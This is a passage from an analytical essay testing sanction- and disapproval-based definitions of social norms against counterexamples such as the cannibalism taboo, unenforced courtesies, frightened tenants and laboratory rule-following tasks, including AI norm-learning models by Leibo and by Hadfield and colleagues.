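# Counterexamples to Defining Social Norms by Sanctions and Expected Disapproval

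## What does it mean to define a norm by its sanctions?

A social norm is a rule about what the members of a group must, may or must not do, which the group in some sense treats as its own. Norms govern how close people stand in conversation, what they wear to a funeral and whether they greet their colleagues in the morning. In most cases no legislature wrote them and no court applies them. Many sociologists, economists and philosophers, and more recently artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, have defined social norms by how groups enforce them. On these definitions, a norm exists where people punish some behaviour or expect others to think badly of them for it. Critics reply with apparent counterexamples: norms that people follow though hardly anyone enforces them, threats that force people to act without creating an obligation (such as a gunman's, an example from the legal philosopher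 H. L. A. Hart), and norms that people uphold through guilt. The dispute matters in practice because some AI systems learn a community's norms by observing what its members punish.

Queueing norms, for example, vary from place to place. Lovett (2025), in *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, compares bus stops in London and Rome. When too many people want the same bus, Londoners form a line and board in order of arrival. Romans don't line up, and whoever is quickest gets on. Lovett thinks a Londoner who jumps the queue acts wrongly and a Roman who pushes forward probably does not, because only London has a queueing norm.

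Suppose that a Londoner who walks to the front of a queue draws glares and a sharp "excuse me", while a Roman who does the same draws no response. On a sanction-based definition, this contrast is the only reason London has a queuing norm and Rome does not. The London norm consists in the glares, or in people's readiness to glare, so it would disappear if Londoners permanently stopped minding, even if they kept lining up. The responses can be very slight. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026), in *What are social norms?*, describe the escalators of the London Underground, where people stand on the right and walk on the left, and locals tut at anyone who blocks the way or stand uncomfortably close to them.

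A sanction is a response by others that rewards or penalises an act. It may be material, like a fine or a bonus, or symbolic, like a frown or an expression of approval. Disapproval is an attitude, which people can hold without acting on it. A passenger who disapproves of a queue-jumper but keeps looking at her phone has not sanctioned him. Expected disapproval is a person's belief that others will think badly of them for an act, whether or not those others do anything about it.

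Norms also differ from habits and conventions. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, borrow Hart's example of a habit, in which everyone in a group drinks tea at breakfast although no rule requires it. They add that virtually all Australians breathe, but nobody would infer an Australian norm of breathing. Conventions, as the philosopher David Lewis defined them in 1969, are regularities that solve coordination problems. It must be common knowledge that almost everyone conforms, expects the others to, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Almost everyone must also want any further person to conform so long as nearly everybody does, and there must be an alternative regularity that they would have wanted any further person to follow if nearly everybody followed it instead. Driving on the left is the usual example. Lewis thought every convention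 was also "a socially enforced norm", since people respond badly to those who depart from it, but Southwood and Eriksson disagree. One reason to distinguish the two is that following a norm can mean giving up an advantage. A late arrival at a crowded bus stop has something to gain by going to the front, whereas no driver who sees an oncoming car is tempted to cross into its lane.

### From punishment to disapproval

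Sanction-based definitions differ in how much enforcement they require for a norm to exist. The most demanding require actual punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1986 that a norm exists wherever people follow a regular pattern of behaviour and others punish them if they depart from it. The sociologist James Coleman held in 1990 that a norm coincides with a set of sanctions that direct a given behaviour. Other sociologists treat enforcement as one of several components. Stephen Benard, in the encyclopedia entry *Norms*, finds three in many social-scientific definitions: a norm prescribes or forbids some behaviour, external sanctions enforce it, and group members recognise it and feel entitled to enforce it. External sanctions are rewards or penalties that come from someone other than the person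 who receives them. Benard uses them to distinguish norms from values, which only internal sanctions such as pride and shame enforce.

A definition in terms of actual punishment has trouble when everyone complies. If no Londoner jumps a queue in March, nobody is punished for it, but it would be odd to conclude that the norm lapsed until April. One way to avoid this problem is to define the norm by expected punishment instead. Early rational-choice theorists treated compliance as a calculation in which people follow a rule because they expect a penalty for breaking it. If breaking the rule brings a gain *g*, and a penalty worth *s* follows with probability *p*, a self-interested person conforms when *ps* > *g*. If a commuter would save ten minutes by going to the front, and minds a public telling-off as much as an hour's wait, she stays in line as long as she puts the chance of a telling-off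 above one in six. She can go on expecting a penalty even after a month in which nobody jumps the queue.

Another repair is to look at what people would do if someone broke the rule. Lawless observes in *Social Norms and Social Practices* that some theorists reduce approval of a rule to something non-normative, such as a disposition to sanction those who break it. On that reading, London has its queuing norm if passengers would glare at a queue-jumper, even if none has appeared in living memory and nobody in the line is thinking about glares. One can read Axelrod's "if they depart from it" the same way. The drawback is that a disposition leaves no record if nothing ever triggers it.

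The weakest definitions leave out punishment and refer only to other people's opinions. Philip Pettit, in *Social Norms and the Internal Point of View* (2018), restates a definition whose first version he published in 1990. The first condition is that almost everyone in the community conforms to a regularity, at least in dealing with people who have not breached it before. The second is that almost everyone expects conformity to earn a good reputation or nonconformity a bad one. The third is that this expectation helps to support their conformity. Pettit adds that a norm is properly social only if people are aware in common that these conditions hold. Under this definition, nobody has to do anything to a queue-jumper, as long as others are watching and the queue-jumper knows it.

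The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses a related idea, the normative expectation, which is the belief that others think one ought to conform. Lawless quotes her 2017 definition, on which a social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most people in their "reference network" follow it and most people in that network think they ought to. The reference network is the set of people whose conduct and judgement the preference depends on. Punishment is not part of this definition, though in 2006 Bicchieri had included a variant condition on which people also believe that others prefer them to conform and may sanction them.

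How closely Bicchieri's account resembles sanction-based definitions therefore depends on interpretation. Lawless argues that Bicchieri moves at times between two motives. In one of her examples, mothers in Sierra Leone do not give newborns colostrum, the first milk, because their mothers-in-law disapprove. A young mother may be deferring to the older woman's judgement or avoiding her anger. Bicchieri's definition resembles Axelrod's if the motive is to avoid anger, but sanctions are incidental to it if the motive is deference.

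A rule can satisfy one of these definitions without satisfying the next. A newcomer, for example, can suffer a punishment he never expected. Lawless notes that, on Bicchieri's definition, a norm can exist even where everyone is mistaken about what others think and hardly anyone in the network really disapproves. The psychologist Robyn Dawes reported a similar error in 1972. Every landlord in one set of interviews was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. From Axelrod to Pettit, the definitions require people to do less and less to a rule-breaker, and a case that refutes one definition may not refute another.

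### Two versions from AI research

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models a human being as something like a large language model. In this model, a person acts by completing patterns, in effect answering the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" The paper defines behaviour as *normative* when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. The glossary of *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives the same definition, and the later paper adds the formal apparatus.

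This account uses the philosopher Ruth Millikan's notion of convention rather than Lewis's. A pattern of behaviour is a convention when people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent, and the definition does not involve preferences or payoffs. The formal test imagines changing someone's memories. Suppose a person remembers that people at crowded bus stops do *a* (join the back), and a fraction *f* of the relevant memories is rewritten so that people did *a′* (walk to the front) instead. The person is sensitive to convention in that context if rewriting all of the memories (*f* = 1) makes *a* less probable and *a′* more probable, and if the probability of *a′* keeps rising as *f* rises. For example, a Londoner given a Roman's memories would push forward. A convention is *generic* when it holds across a large group of people who are mostly strangers to one another. A family's way of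 celebrating birthdays is a convention of *narrow* scope and cannot make anything normative in this sense.

In words, a sanction for Leibo and colleagues is an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. In symbols, it is a piece of socially caused information *s* which, when it enters the context *c*, reverses the order of two probabilities:

*p*(*a′* | *c*) > *p*(*a* | *c*), but *p*(*a′* | *c*, *s*) < *p*(*a* | *c*, *s*).

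The glare makes the hurried passenger less likely to walk to the front and more likely to join the back. A person is sensitive to a sanction *s* if remembering a stranger who did *a′* and received *s* makes her less likely to do *a′* herself. Choosing *a* over *a′* in context *c* is normative when, under at least one convention of generic scope, choosing *a* draws approval, choosing *a′* draws disapproval, or both.

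A sanction need not hurt anyone under this definition. Leibo and colleagues give the example of someone who remarks to a friend that the prime minister's conduct was inappropriate. The prime minister never hears of it, but the friend has learned something about what people in that office may do. The theory therefore differs from rational-choice accounts, in which a sanction matters because it changes somebody's payoff. The symbolic definition, however, covers more cases than the verbal one. A stranger who mentions that the next bus is empty may reverse a passenger's choice, and so meet the symbolic definition, without approving or disapproving of anything. The verbal definition relies heavily on the words about approval and disapproval to exclude such cases, and Leibo and colleagues hold that people learn by convention what counts as approval.

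The other account comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, who published it in 2012 and 2014. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell apply it to AI in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The model begins with self-interested agents with no built-in concern for others. It also includes a "classification institution", which sorts behaviour into punishable and not punishable for the whole group. This may be a court, a legislature, or just the group's shared habits of talk and criticism.

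The model's central question is how such agents come to punish at all, and to punish the same things. Punishment here means punishment by third parties, whom the act did not harm, and it includes mockery, criticism, exclusion and ostracism as well as material loss. Hadfield and her co-authors mention three possible reasons why anyone would take the trouble to punish. People may have an innate taste for it, they may be punished themselves if they fail to punish, or they may want to signal that they still support the existing order and do not want it to collapse. Once agents punish whatever the institution marks as punishable, self-interested agents comply, because they avoid what others predictably punish. Norms are the output of this equilibrium. Since Hadfield and Weingast want to explain norms, they take classification, not norms, as their primitive notion.

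Both accounts require the pattern of punishment to be shared. A single passenger who glares at large umbrellas out of a private grudge does not create a norm against them. The accounts differ over why sanctions work. Hadfield and Weingast treat sanctions as losses to agents who maximise something. Their model assumes nothing else about the agents, so they can extend it to artificial ones. Leibo and colleagues treat sanctions more like text that a reader absorbs. Hadfield and her co-authors go on to define *normative competence*, roughly an agent's ability to work out a community's norms and act on them, as the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to particular behaviours and adjust.

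### Why define norms this way?

Defining a norm by its sanctions is appealing partly because sanctions are visible. Beliefs about what people ought to do are private, and people may answer a questionnaire about them politely rather than truthfully, but an observer at a bus stop can count how often people glare. Hadfield and her co-authors make a similar point about groups that have never written their rules down, where one can look at what people reliably avoid and what they punish when it occurs. They accept that one might also ask the members, since norms can survive in shared beliefs while behaviour departs from them.

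Sanctions also distinguish norms from other regularities, which behaviour alone cannot do. Most people sleep at night, but Pettit's conditions exclude this because others are indifferent to whether one does it. They also exclude saving for old age, because people do not save in order to win good opinions, and heroic ideals, because people applaud these but rarely live up to them. Similarly, lining up at a bus stop is a habit rather than a norm if nobody minds when one person does not do it.

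The strongest attraction of defining norms by sanctions is probably explanatory. Many norms require people to act against their own interests, so a theorist who assumes self-interest needs to explain why these norms last. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Now suppose others impose a penalty *s* on every defection. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 5 − *s*, which is less than 3 once *s* exceeds 2, and mutual cooperation becomes stable. An experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Arno Riedl (2013), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, is consistent with this explanation. Groups of subjects paid into a common fund, and in some groups the members differed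 in how much they had, could contribute or stood to gain. When members could not punish one another, contributions in every group fell towards zero. When they could, a sizeable share of the groups came to contribute in line with a rule of maximum contributions, and others followed some rule of fair shares.

The explanation has a well-known gap: punishing people also takes effort. Everyone in the queue benefits if someone confronts the queue-jumper, but everyone would prefer that someone else do it. Axelrod proposed "metanorms" that require people to punish those who break ordinary norms, but then somebody has to enforce the metanorms. Pettit's version avoids this regress because forming a low opinion of someone takes no effort. Hadfield and Weingast put the problem at the centre of their model. Sanction theorists have worked hardest at explaining why sanctions occur, which is different from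 showing that norms consist in them.

### What a counterexample has to show

Taken as a definition, the sanction theory is that a norm exists if and only if the right pattern of sanctions exists. Leibo and colleagues describe norms as "inseparable from sanctioning", and they treat the statement that an action is normative as equivalent to the statement that a community's conventional sanctions back it. A case with a norm but no sanctions would show that sanctions are not necessary (a *necessity counterexample*), and a case with sanctions but no norm would show that they are not sufficient (a *sufficiency counterexample*). The definitions that Benard describes already require more than sanctions, so they are open only, or almost only, to necessity counterexamples. Regular punishment with no recognised rule behind it would not refute them.

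A counterexample must also fit the definition it is meant to refute. A norm that nobody enforced this year is a problem for a definition by actual punishment, but not for a dispositional one. A critic of the dispositional definition needs a norm whose violation nobody would punish, and a critic of Pettit's needs one whose followers do not expect disapproval for breaking it. Moving from actual punishment to dispositions, and then to expected disapproval, makes necessity counterexamples harder to find. It also removes some of the approach's appeal, because dispositions cannot be observed directly, as punishments can.

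A fair counterexample has to rest on signs of a norm that both sides accept. If the critic simply asserts that a case contains a norm and the defender denies it, they are only exchanging definitions. Leibo and colleagues say that theories with different explanatory targets are best seen as disagreeing about what words like "norm" refer to, and a defender could extend that reply to any awkward example. But we learn nothing about the rules people actually live by from a definition that no example could count against. Southwood and Eriksson supply some signs that both sides can accept. People who accept a rule criticise those who break it, and regard such criticism as legitimate when they are criticised themselves. For them the rule has *normative force*, meaning that it is a reason to act and a ground for criticism, in addition to any penalty for breaking it. The defender may object that criticism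 is itself a sanction. Voiced criticism is, but a person can judge that someone deserves criticism without voicing it.

Much of the literature conflates three claims about how sanctions relate to norms, and a counterexample bears on each differently. The first is that sanctions *constitute* norms, so that the norm at the bus stop consists in the glares. A single genuine counterexample refutes this claim. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this relation "grounding", meaning that in virtue of which a norm exists, and distinguish it from causing. They think the tutting on the escalators helps to create the norm there, but only because it communicates that people want everyone to be under an obligation. Nods and spoken agreement can communicate the same thing. On their view, a penalty by itself gives a person a prudential reason to comply but does not create the obligation.

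The claim that sanctions *sustain* norms is causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* says that rules typically show up in regularities of behaviour and that sanctions keep those regularities in place. A norm that lasts without enforcement doesn't refute a claim about what typically happens, just as one healthy lifelong smoker doesn't refute the claim that smoking kills. Reuben and Riedl's experiment supports the causal claim but leaves the constitutive one open. In their survey, people outside the game also had definite but conflicting views about how much the players ought to contribute, so punishment may have determined which rule a group followed without being what made it a rule.

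The most modest claim is that sanctions are evidence of norms. A Roman who sees a Londoner tut at a queue-jumper learns something about London's norms, whatever norms consist of. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population adopt its norms by observing sanctions. A single counterexample doesn't refute the claim that sanctions are evidence, but it matters how often they mislead observers and in which direction. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who lived among the Ik of Uganda during a famine, reported in 1972 that hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share what they caught. An observer who recorded only refusals to share, and the anger that followed them, might have found nothing to record. Yet it is hard to explain why starving men hunted alone unless they still had a norm of sharing and were trying to avoid its demands.

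## Can a norm exist if violations are hardly ever punished?

The most obvious candidate for a counterexample to the claim that norms require sanctions is a norm that people follow although others hardly ever punish violations. Punishment may be rare for different reasons: nobody breaks the rule, people see violations and let them pass, or nobody can find out about them.

Hardly anyone breaks the taboo on cannibalism. The sociologist Robin Williams, in an older encyclopedia article headed *Norms*, lists it among a society's *mores*, the customs people consider most binding and punish most severely. Yet a town can go for centuries without punishing anyone for cannibalism, because no one there commits it.

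Minor courtesies are different, because people often neglect them. An office may have a norm of greeting colleagues in the morning, but someone who walks past in silence will usually go unpunished. Griffiths, a sociologist of law, describes something similar on his train journeys. He hopes for a quiet compartment, but other people sometimes sit down and start to talk, and he usually does nothing until the train reaches Amersfoort.

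In other cases nobody can respond to a violation. A guest who is alone in the house finds her host's diary and could read it without leaving a trace. Most people would think she ought not to. *Explaining Norms* (Gaus 2014), a review of a book by Geoffrey Brennan and three colleagues, retells an imaginary case from the book. A group of "Moldovans" all judge that one should not urinate in public pools, and they know that the others judge so too. They all do it anyway and feel guilty, and each wrongly believes that everyone else complies. Brennan and his colleagues conclude that the Moldovans do have the norm. They meant the case to refute definitions that require people to comply, but it is also a case in which nobody is punished.

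Sanctions are rare when people seldom break a rule, seldom notice breaches, or seldom punish the breaches they notice. Let *v* be the share of opportunities at which somebody breaks the rule, *d* the chance that anyone notices a breach, and *r* the chance that those who notice it respond with a sanction. The share of opportunities that end in a sanction is then *v* × *d* × *r*. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters people omit 200 greetings, and that others notice every omission but rebuke only one in a hundred. That makes two rebukes. Now suppose that 1,000 guests have a chance to read a diary, 200 read it, and hosts catch one reader in a hundred and rebuke everyone they catch. That also makes two rebukes. Someone who counted only rebukes could not tell the indifferent colleagues from the indignant hosts. The enforcement rate, which is the share of violations that draw a sanction, is *d* × *r*,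 or 1 per cent in both cases. The taboo has no observed enforcement rate because nobody violates it.

In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) asked 257 Dutch adults to report over two weeks on behaviour that they considered immoral, unacceptable or improper. The participants had confronted the offender in 35.4 per cent of cases (42.6 per cent when they had been physically present), told someone else about the behaviour in 44.1 per cent, and avoided the offender in 34.8 per cent. Because one breach can draw several responses, these figures do not show how many drew none, and people probably forget to report trivial breaches. But even among the breaches that people thought worth reporting, most led to no confrontation. Confrontation was much rarer when a stranger had wronged another stranger, which is the sort of case that third-party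 punishment has to cover.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

A sanction theorist can reply that the most effective threats are those nobody has to carry out. Suppose that a person gains 3 by breaking a rule, loses 10 if she is punished, and puts the chance of punishment at *p*. If she is self-interested, she complies when her expected loss, 10*p*, is at least 3, which means *p* is at least 0.3. (At exactly 0.3 she is indifferent, and we can assume that she complies.) If everyone in the group is in her position, nobody breaks the rule, and an observer who watches a million opportunities to break it sees no punishment. The threat then explains why there is no punishment, so the absence of punishment is not evidence against the threat.

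This answers the taboo case well. People expect a cannibal to suffer for it, and that expectation may be part of why there are no cannibals. But the answer depends on *p*, the product of *d* and *r*, being high. If witnesses confront offenders as often as Molho's participants did when they were present, *r* is about 0.43, and *p* reaches 0.3 only if witnesses notice at least 70 per cent of breaches.

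If the chance of punishment falls to 0.01, the expected penalty falls to 0.1, and a self-interested person who breaks the rule gains 2.9 on average. To deter her, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to 300, or the gain would have to fall to 0.1. If she breaks the rule a hundred times, she has a 63 per cent chance of being punished at least once, but she gains 300 against a total expected penalty of 10. If people in this position still comply, an observer sees no punishment, just as when *p* was 0.3, but the threat of punishment no longer explains their compliance.

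A sanction theorist could reply in three ways. The first is that people overestimate the chance of punishment and act on that estimate, since they can't learn that breaking a rule is safe if nobody breaks it. That could be true of a rule with a frightening reputation, but it needs separate evidence, and it is hard to believe of the guest with the diary, who knows that the house is empty. The second is that some penalties really are worth 300. A prison sentence may be, but a colleague's cold look is not. The third is to count penalties that nobody has to impose. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* (Posner and Rasmusen 1999) includes "automatic sanctions", such as the crash that results from driving on the wrong side of the road. Such a sanction is close to certain and needs no witnesses, but it isn't a response by others to a breach, and nothing like it happens to someone who reads a diary or ignores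 a colleague.

The guest may refrain from reading out of habit or guilt, or simply because she accepts the rule and does not treat the matter as open. Hoeft (2025) cites the legal philosopher Joseph Raz for the idea that, without legal norms, people might weigh all their reasons, much as economists imagine. When the stakes are low, having a norm saves them the trouble. A guest who accepts a norm of privacy in this way has not calculated that 0.1 is less than 3 and then made an exception.

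A threat that is never used may also lose its credibility. *Does ignorance promote norm compliance?* considers norms that third parties enforce for a reward, such as ticket inspectors who earn a bonus for each fare-dodger they catch. Inspectors who believe there are few hidden violations put less effort into looking for them, and violations then increase. In the terms used above, a long period without visible breaches lowers *d*, and once *p* drops below 0.3, self-interested people start breaking the rule. The argument applies less clearly to a queue, where nobody is paid to enforce the rule. But if inspectors do relax and people still buy tickets, it is hard to attribute that compliance to the inspectors.

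### How much reaction is enough?

Anyone who defines norms by reactions must also decide how likely or how strong the reaction has to be. The sociologist Jack Gibbs worked on this problem in a 1965 paper, in which he criticised the existing definitions and classified norms by how a group evaluates a kind of behaviour, whether it expects that behaviour, and how it reacts. This gave him nineteen types of norm, four of which he thought might have no real instances. In his later article for the encyclopedia, he explained that he preferred a classification to a single definition because an attribute that defines one type of norm may be contingent for another. The prospect of enforcement may be essential to a law, for example, while sociologists often define customs without mentioning negative reactions.

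Gibbs pointed out that someone may declare emphatically what people ought to do and then seem indifferent when they do something else. He saw merit in the sanction-based argument that if most of a group is like this, the group has an opinion but no norm. One could then test for a norm by asking whether people typically react negatively to a breach. Gibbs objected that nobody had made this test precise, for example by specifying whether the reaction must be overt. If a private wince counts, the definition has moved from punishment to disapproval. He thought that calling the reaction a "sanction" did not help, because that word is no clearer than "negative reaction".

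It is also unclear what "typically" means. Gibbs discussed the sociologist Max Weber's definition of law, which requires a "high probability" that somebody will try to prevent, avenge or put right a breach. Weber gave no number, and Gibbs thought that any number, such as 50 per cent, would be arbitrary. He made the same complaint about informal norms. Most Americans probably believed that first cousins should not marry, but he doubted that every such marriage provoked a negative reaction. He also noticed that force may be rare when a law agrees with people's other norms. If law were defined by how often officials used force, the most widely accepted laws would then rank lowest.

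Gibbs did, however, have a reply to the argument about low probabilities. Critics had complained that definitions of law by coercion do not explain why people obey. He answered that why people conform is an empirical question, which a definition does not answer. A sanction theorist could therefore admit that a 1 per cent chance of punishment doesn't make anyone conform, and still maintain that the norm consists in that 1 per cent chance. This is consistent, but it gives up the approach's main attraction, its explanation of why people act against their own interests. Without that explanation, it is hard to see why a 1 per cent chance of a rebuke should make something a norm when a chance of, say, 0.1 per cent does not.

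Anthropologists' surveys are strong evidence against defining norms by organised punishment, but weaker evidence against a definition that also counts informal disapproval, such as a frown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, work by A. S. Diamond (1935) and E. A. Hoebel (1954) has shown that not all social norms involve sanctions. Gibbs cited the same two authors for the more cautious claim that societies differ considerably in how many of their norms, and which ones, they back with *organised* sanctions. A group without courts or police may still often respond to violations informally, for example by sneering.

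### Would they punish if it happened?

The dispositional version requires only that people would punish a breach if they noticed it, so it can account for both the taboo and the diary. A town that has never had a cannibal would certainly punish one, and a host who walked in on her guest would be furious. The diary is therefore a counterexample to definitions by actual or expected punishment, but not to the dispositional definition. The same goes for the Moldovans, who would presumably object if they caught a neighbour in the act.

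Breaches that people notice but don't punish are harder for a sanctions-based definition to accommodate. A defender can still say that we need to look at more than a single breach. As Williams remarks in his encyclopedia article, people in ordinary relationships do not insist on every detail of every norm, and sanctions tend to concern the relationship as a whole. People don't mind one missed greeting, but they may avoid having lunch with a colleague who never greets anyone. This is probably right for many courtesies, so a critic has to find people who notice a breach, mind it, and would not respond however often it happened.

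Some groups may be too weak or too frightened to respond. Molho and colleagues found that people with less power than the offender confronted him less often and were more likely to gossip about him or avoid him. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* adds that people who confront an offender risk being disliked and avoided themselves. Imagine tenants whose landlord lets himself into their flats without knocking. None would dare complain to him, but they would complain to one another, so on a broad notion of sanction they are still disposed to punish. Now suppose informers report all such talk and the tenants have nowhere else to live. They say nothing and are perfectly polite to him. Each still thinks a landlord ought to knock, and each knows the others think so.

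A defender may answer that these tenants *would* punish the landlord if it were safe. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if dropped, and fear may hide a disposition in the same way. This seems fair, but it makes the definition harder to apply. Without fear, the tenants might shout at the landlord about his unannounced visits, and also about his expensive car and his singing. Some of this shouting would enforce a norm and some would only express dislike. To tell them apart, one has to ask which of these things the tenants think he ought not to do, and that is a question about their attitudes, which the definition was supposed to replace.

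Tolerance raises a different difficulty, because tolerant people let violations pass even when they could safely object. Imagine a religious community whose members believe in greeting everyone they meet, and believe even more firmly that nobody should reproach anyone. They never object when someone fails to greet them. Yet they teach their children to greet people, and those who forget apologise without prompting. Leibo and his colleagues could say that the teaching is itself a sanction, since it conveys approval of greeting. That would save the definition, but almost any statement of a rule would then count as enforcing it.

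Gaus has doubts about arguing from imagined cases. He sees no reason why the way English speakers use the word "norm" should fit the best explanatory model of how people behave, and he would accept a powerful model that missed the occasional case in which everyone is mistaken. This supports an economist who uses Axelrod's definition to predict when cooperation will last. It is less help to someone who claims that norms consist in dispositions to punish, because that claim covers all norms, including those of frightened tenants.

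The tenants and the religious community also suggest that being *entitled* to criticise is different from being *disposed* to. A shy passenger is entitled to tell a queue-jumper to go to the back, even if she never would, while a drunk who shouts at everyone in the line is disposed to punish them but not entitled to. According to Gaus, Brennan and his colleagues think the main function of norms is to make people accountable to one another, and accountability means that others have a recognised right to determine how one behaves. That right can exist even if nobody exercises it. Gaus complains, however, that their definition does not show where the right comes from. The definition requires normative attitudes, such as disapproval, that many members hold and know one another to hold. Gaus says that he disapproves of eating sushi but does not hold people who like it accountable.

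A sanction theorist might try to translate entitlement into dispositions too. Gibbs mentions one way, which is to identify a law by a high probability of enforcement and a low probability of retaliation against the enforcer. For informal norms, this would mean that passengers are entitled to rebuke a queue-jumper if he would not retaliate. But people also put up with treatment from those they fear. Even if the landlord could fine his tenants for humming on the stairs without meeting resistance, it would not follow that they recognised his right to do it.

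The last objection concerns the order of explanation. Passengers at a London bus stop would glare at someone who walked to the front, but not at someone who walked past on his way to the chemist. The natural explanation is that the first person broke the rule about queueing. If so, the rule explains the disposition to glare and cannot consist in it. Gibbs made a related point about definitions that infer norms from what people do. Someone who defines a norm as conformity cannot then use the norm to explain the conformity without circularity. Similarly, if a norm is a disposition to glare, saying that the passengers glared because there is a norm comes close to saying that they glared because they tend to glare.

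Sanction theorists can reply that each passenger may be ready to glare because of how the *others* are disposed to react, so no disposition has to explain itself. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the classification institution comes first and norms are the result. This reply works if one can describe the classification and the punishers without mentioning norms. Lawless doubts that anyone can do this for the related idea of a reference network. The young mother in Bicchieri's example defers to her mother-in-law, and not to any other woman of the same age, because the community already has norms about whose judgement counts. The institution that decides what is punishable may also depend on existing norms, since its members need some standing to decide it. Still, norms don't always come before dispositions in the explanation. A newcomer can learn to queue because others glare at her, though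 they usually glare because there is already a rule.

### Has an unenforced rule lapsed?

A rule that nobody has enforced for a long time may no longer be a norm. Hechter and Opp, in *Introduction*, mention the duel, in which a man was prepared to lose his life to save his honour. Today men let insults pass in front of witnesses every day, and the witnesses neither punish them nor think less of them. Unpunished violations in plain view are some evidence that a norm has lapsed, but an absence of violations is not. Nobody in the average town is punished for cannibalism, because nobody there commits it, yet the norm against it still exists.

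Rare punishment is inconclusive evidence that a norm has ended, because people also overlook violations of norms they still hold. Hechter and Opp distinguish two families of definition, which differ on when a norm ends. If a norm is a regularity that others enforce by imposing costs on people who deviate, it ends when the costs do. If it is a belief that people ought to act in some way, it ends when they stop believing it. If a city dismisses its ticket inspectors to save money, passengers may still think that they ought to pay, in which case the norm continues without enforcement. If the police stop fining people who drive small snowploughs along the pavement because residents find the fines absurd, the norm probably ended first, and enforcement stopped as a result. The fines stop in both cases, so an observer who looked only at them could not tell whether the norm still existed.

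*Doesn't everybody jaywalk?* (Wylie and Gantman, 2023) uses the term "phantom rules" for official rules, such as the ban on jaywalking, that people often break and authorities rarely enforce. The Psychologist reports a study in which participants compared violations of phantom rules with violations of social norms, such as talking during a film or telling a racist joke. They rated the phantom rule violations as more common, but also as less morally acceptable and more deserving of punishment. They therefore still regarded the phantom rules as rules, despite frequent violations and rare fines. They also thought that phantom rules were enforced more often than the social norms. These were impressions, not counts of actual enforcement, but they suggest that people can recognise a norm against talking in the cinema while expecting less punishment for breaking it than for jaywalking.

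Occasional enforcement does not prove that a rule is a social norm. Wylie and Gantman argue that whether a phantom violation seems punishable depends heavily on the observer's motives. Someone may punish a neighbour he dislikes for breaking a forgotten bylaw, and be willing to do it again, without caring about the bylaw itself.

A more telling test is how people react when they learn how often others break the rule. The sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued in 1968 that a society which exposed every deviation would ruin its own norms. People comply partly because they believe violations are rare, and their ignorance keeps the burden of punishing low. Opp's *The Beneficial and Unintended Consequences of False Beliefs about Norm Violation* makes the same argument about fare-dodging on the underground. If passengers discovered it was widespread, more of them would do it and fewer would accept the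 rule. They might expect less punishment, or they might have been willing to pay only as long as others did. *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, by Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut, separates these two mechanisms by removing any threat of punishment.

Opp's counterexample is the sexual abuse of children by clergy, which became a public scandal in 2009 and 2010. Here too sanctions had been rare and people had believed that violations were rare, but he judges that the disclosures strengthened the norm. He explains the difference by how useful people think a norm is. When they learn that breaches are widespread, they are reminded of the harm that an important norm prevents, but find an excuse to abandon a trivial one. Opp presents both cases as illustrations of a model and calls for experiments and surveys to test it. If he is right, the norm against abuse persisted through years when hardly anyone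 enforced it, even though a count of punishments from those years would have made it look weaker than the rule about tickets.

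## Do people follow rules when nobody can punish them?

In everyday life it is hard to know how likely people think punishment is, so a sanction theorist can often reply that they overestimate it. Experimenters can set the chance of punishment at zero, make that clear to participants, and count how many follow the rule anyway. If people conform only when *ps* > *g*, as early rational-choice theorists held, almost nobody should follow a costly rule in such experiments.

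Much of this research builds on a task that Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) devised in *Norms Make Preferences Social* to help explain why strangers share money and cooperate in anonymous laboratory games. The economists suspected that people bring social norms into the laboratory and differ in how much they mind breaking them. To measure this, they needed a rule that people could break without affecting anyone else. Each participant used a "Walk" button to move a stick figure past five traffic lights on a screen. Participants lost money for every second they waited, and the instructions said that the rule was to wait for green. In this first version, 62.5 per cent of participants followed the rule.

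Kimbrough and Vostroknutov describe such people with a simple formula. Suppose someone divides 2 units of money between herself and a stranger who has no say, and the norm is to split equally. If she keeps *x*, her utility is

*U*(*x*) = *x* − *φ* · *g*(|*x* − 1|),

where *g* is a cost that rises ever more steeply as she departs from the equal split, and *φ* is her sensitivity to norms. If *g* is the square of the departure, a person with *φ* = 2 keeps 1.25, and a person with *φ* = 0.5 or less keeps everything. Breaking the norm has a cost in this formula although nobody punishes her. The formula leaves open whether the cost is guilt, discomfort at what others would think, or something else.

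The researchers then sorted participants into groups by how long they had waited at the lights, without telling them, and had each group play a repeated game in which members pay into a common fund. Contributions held up in groups of rule-followers but fell quickly in groups of rule-breakers. In unsorted groups, waiting time did not predict contributions. This suggests that the traffic-light task measures respect for rules rather than general kindness, since a kind person would presumably have contributed more in any group.

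### One red light

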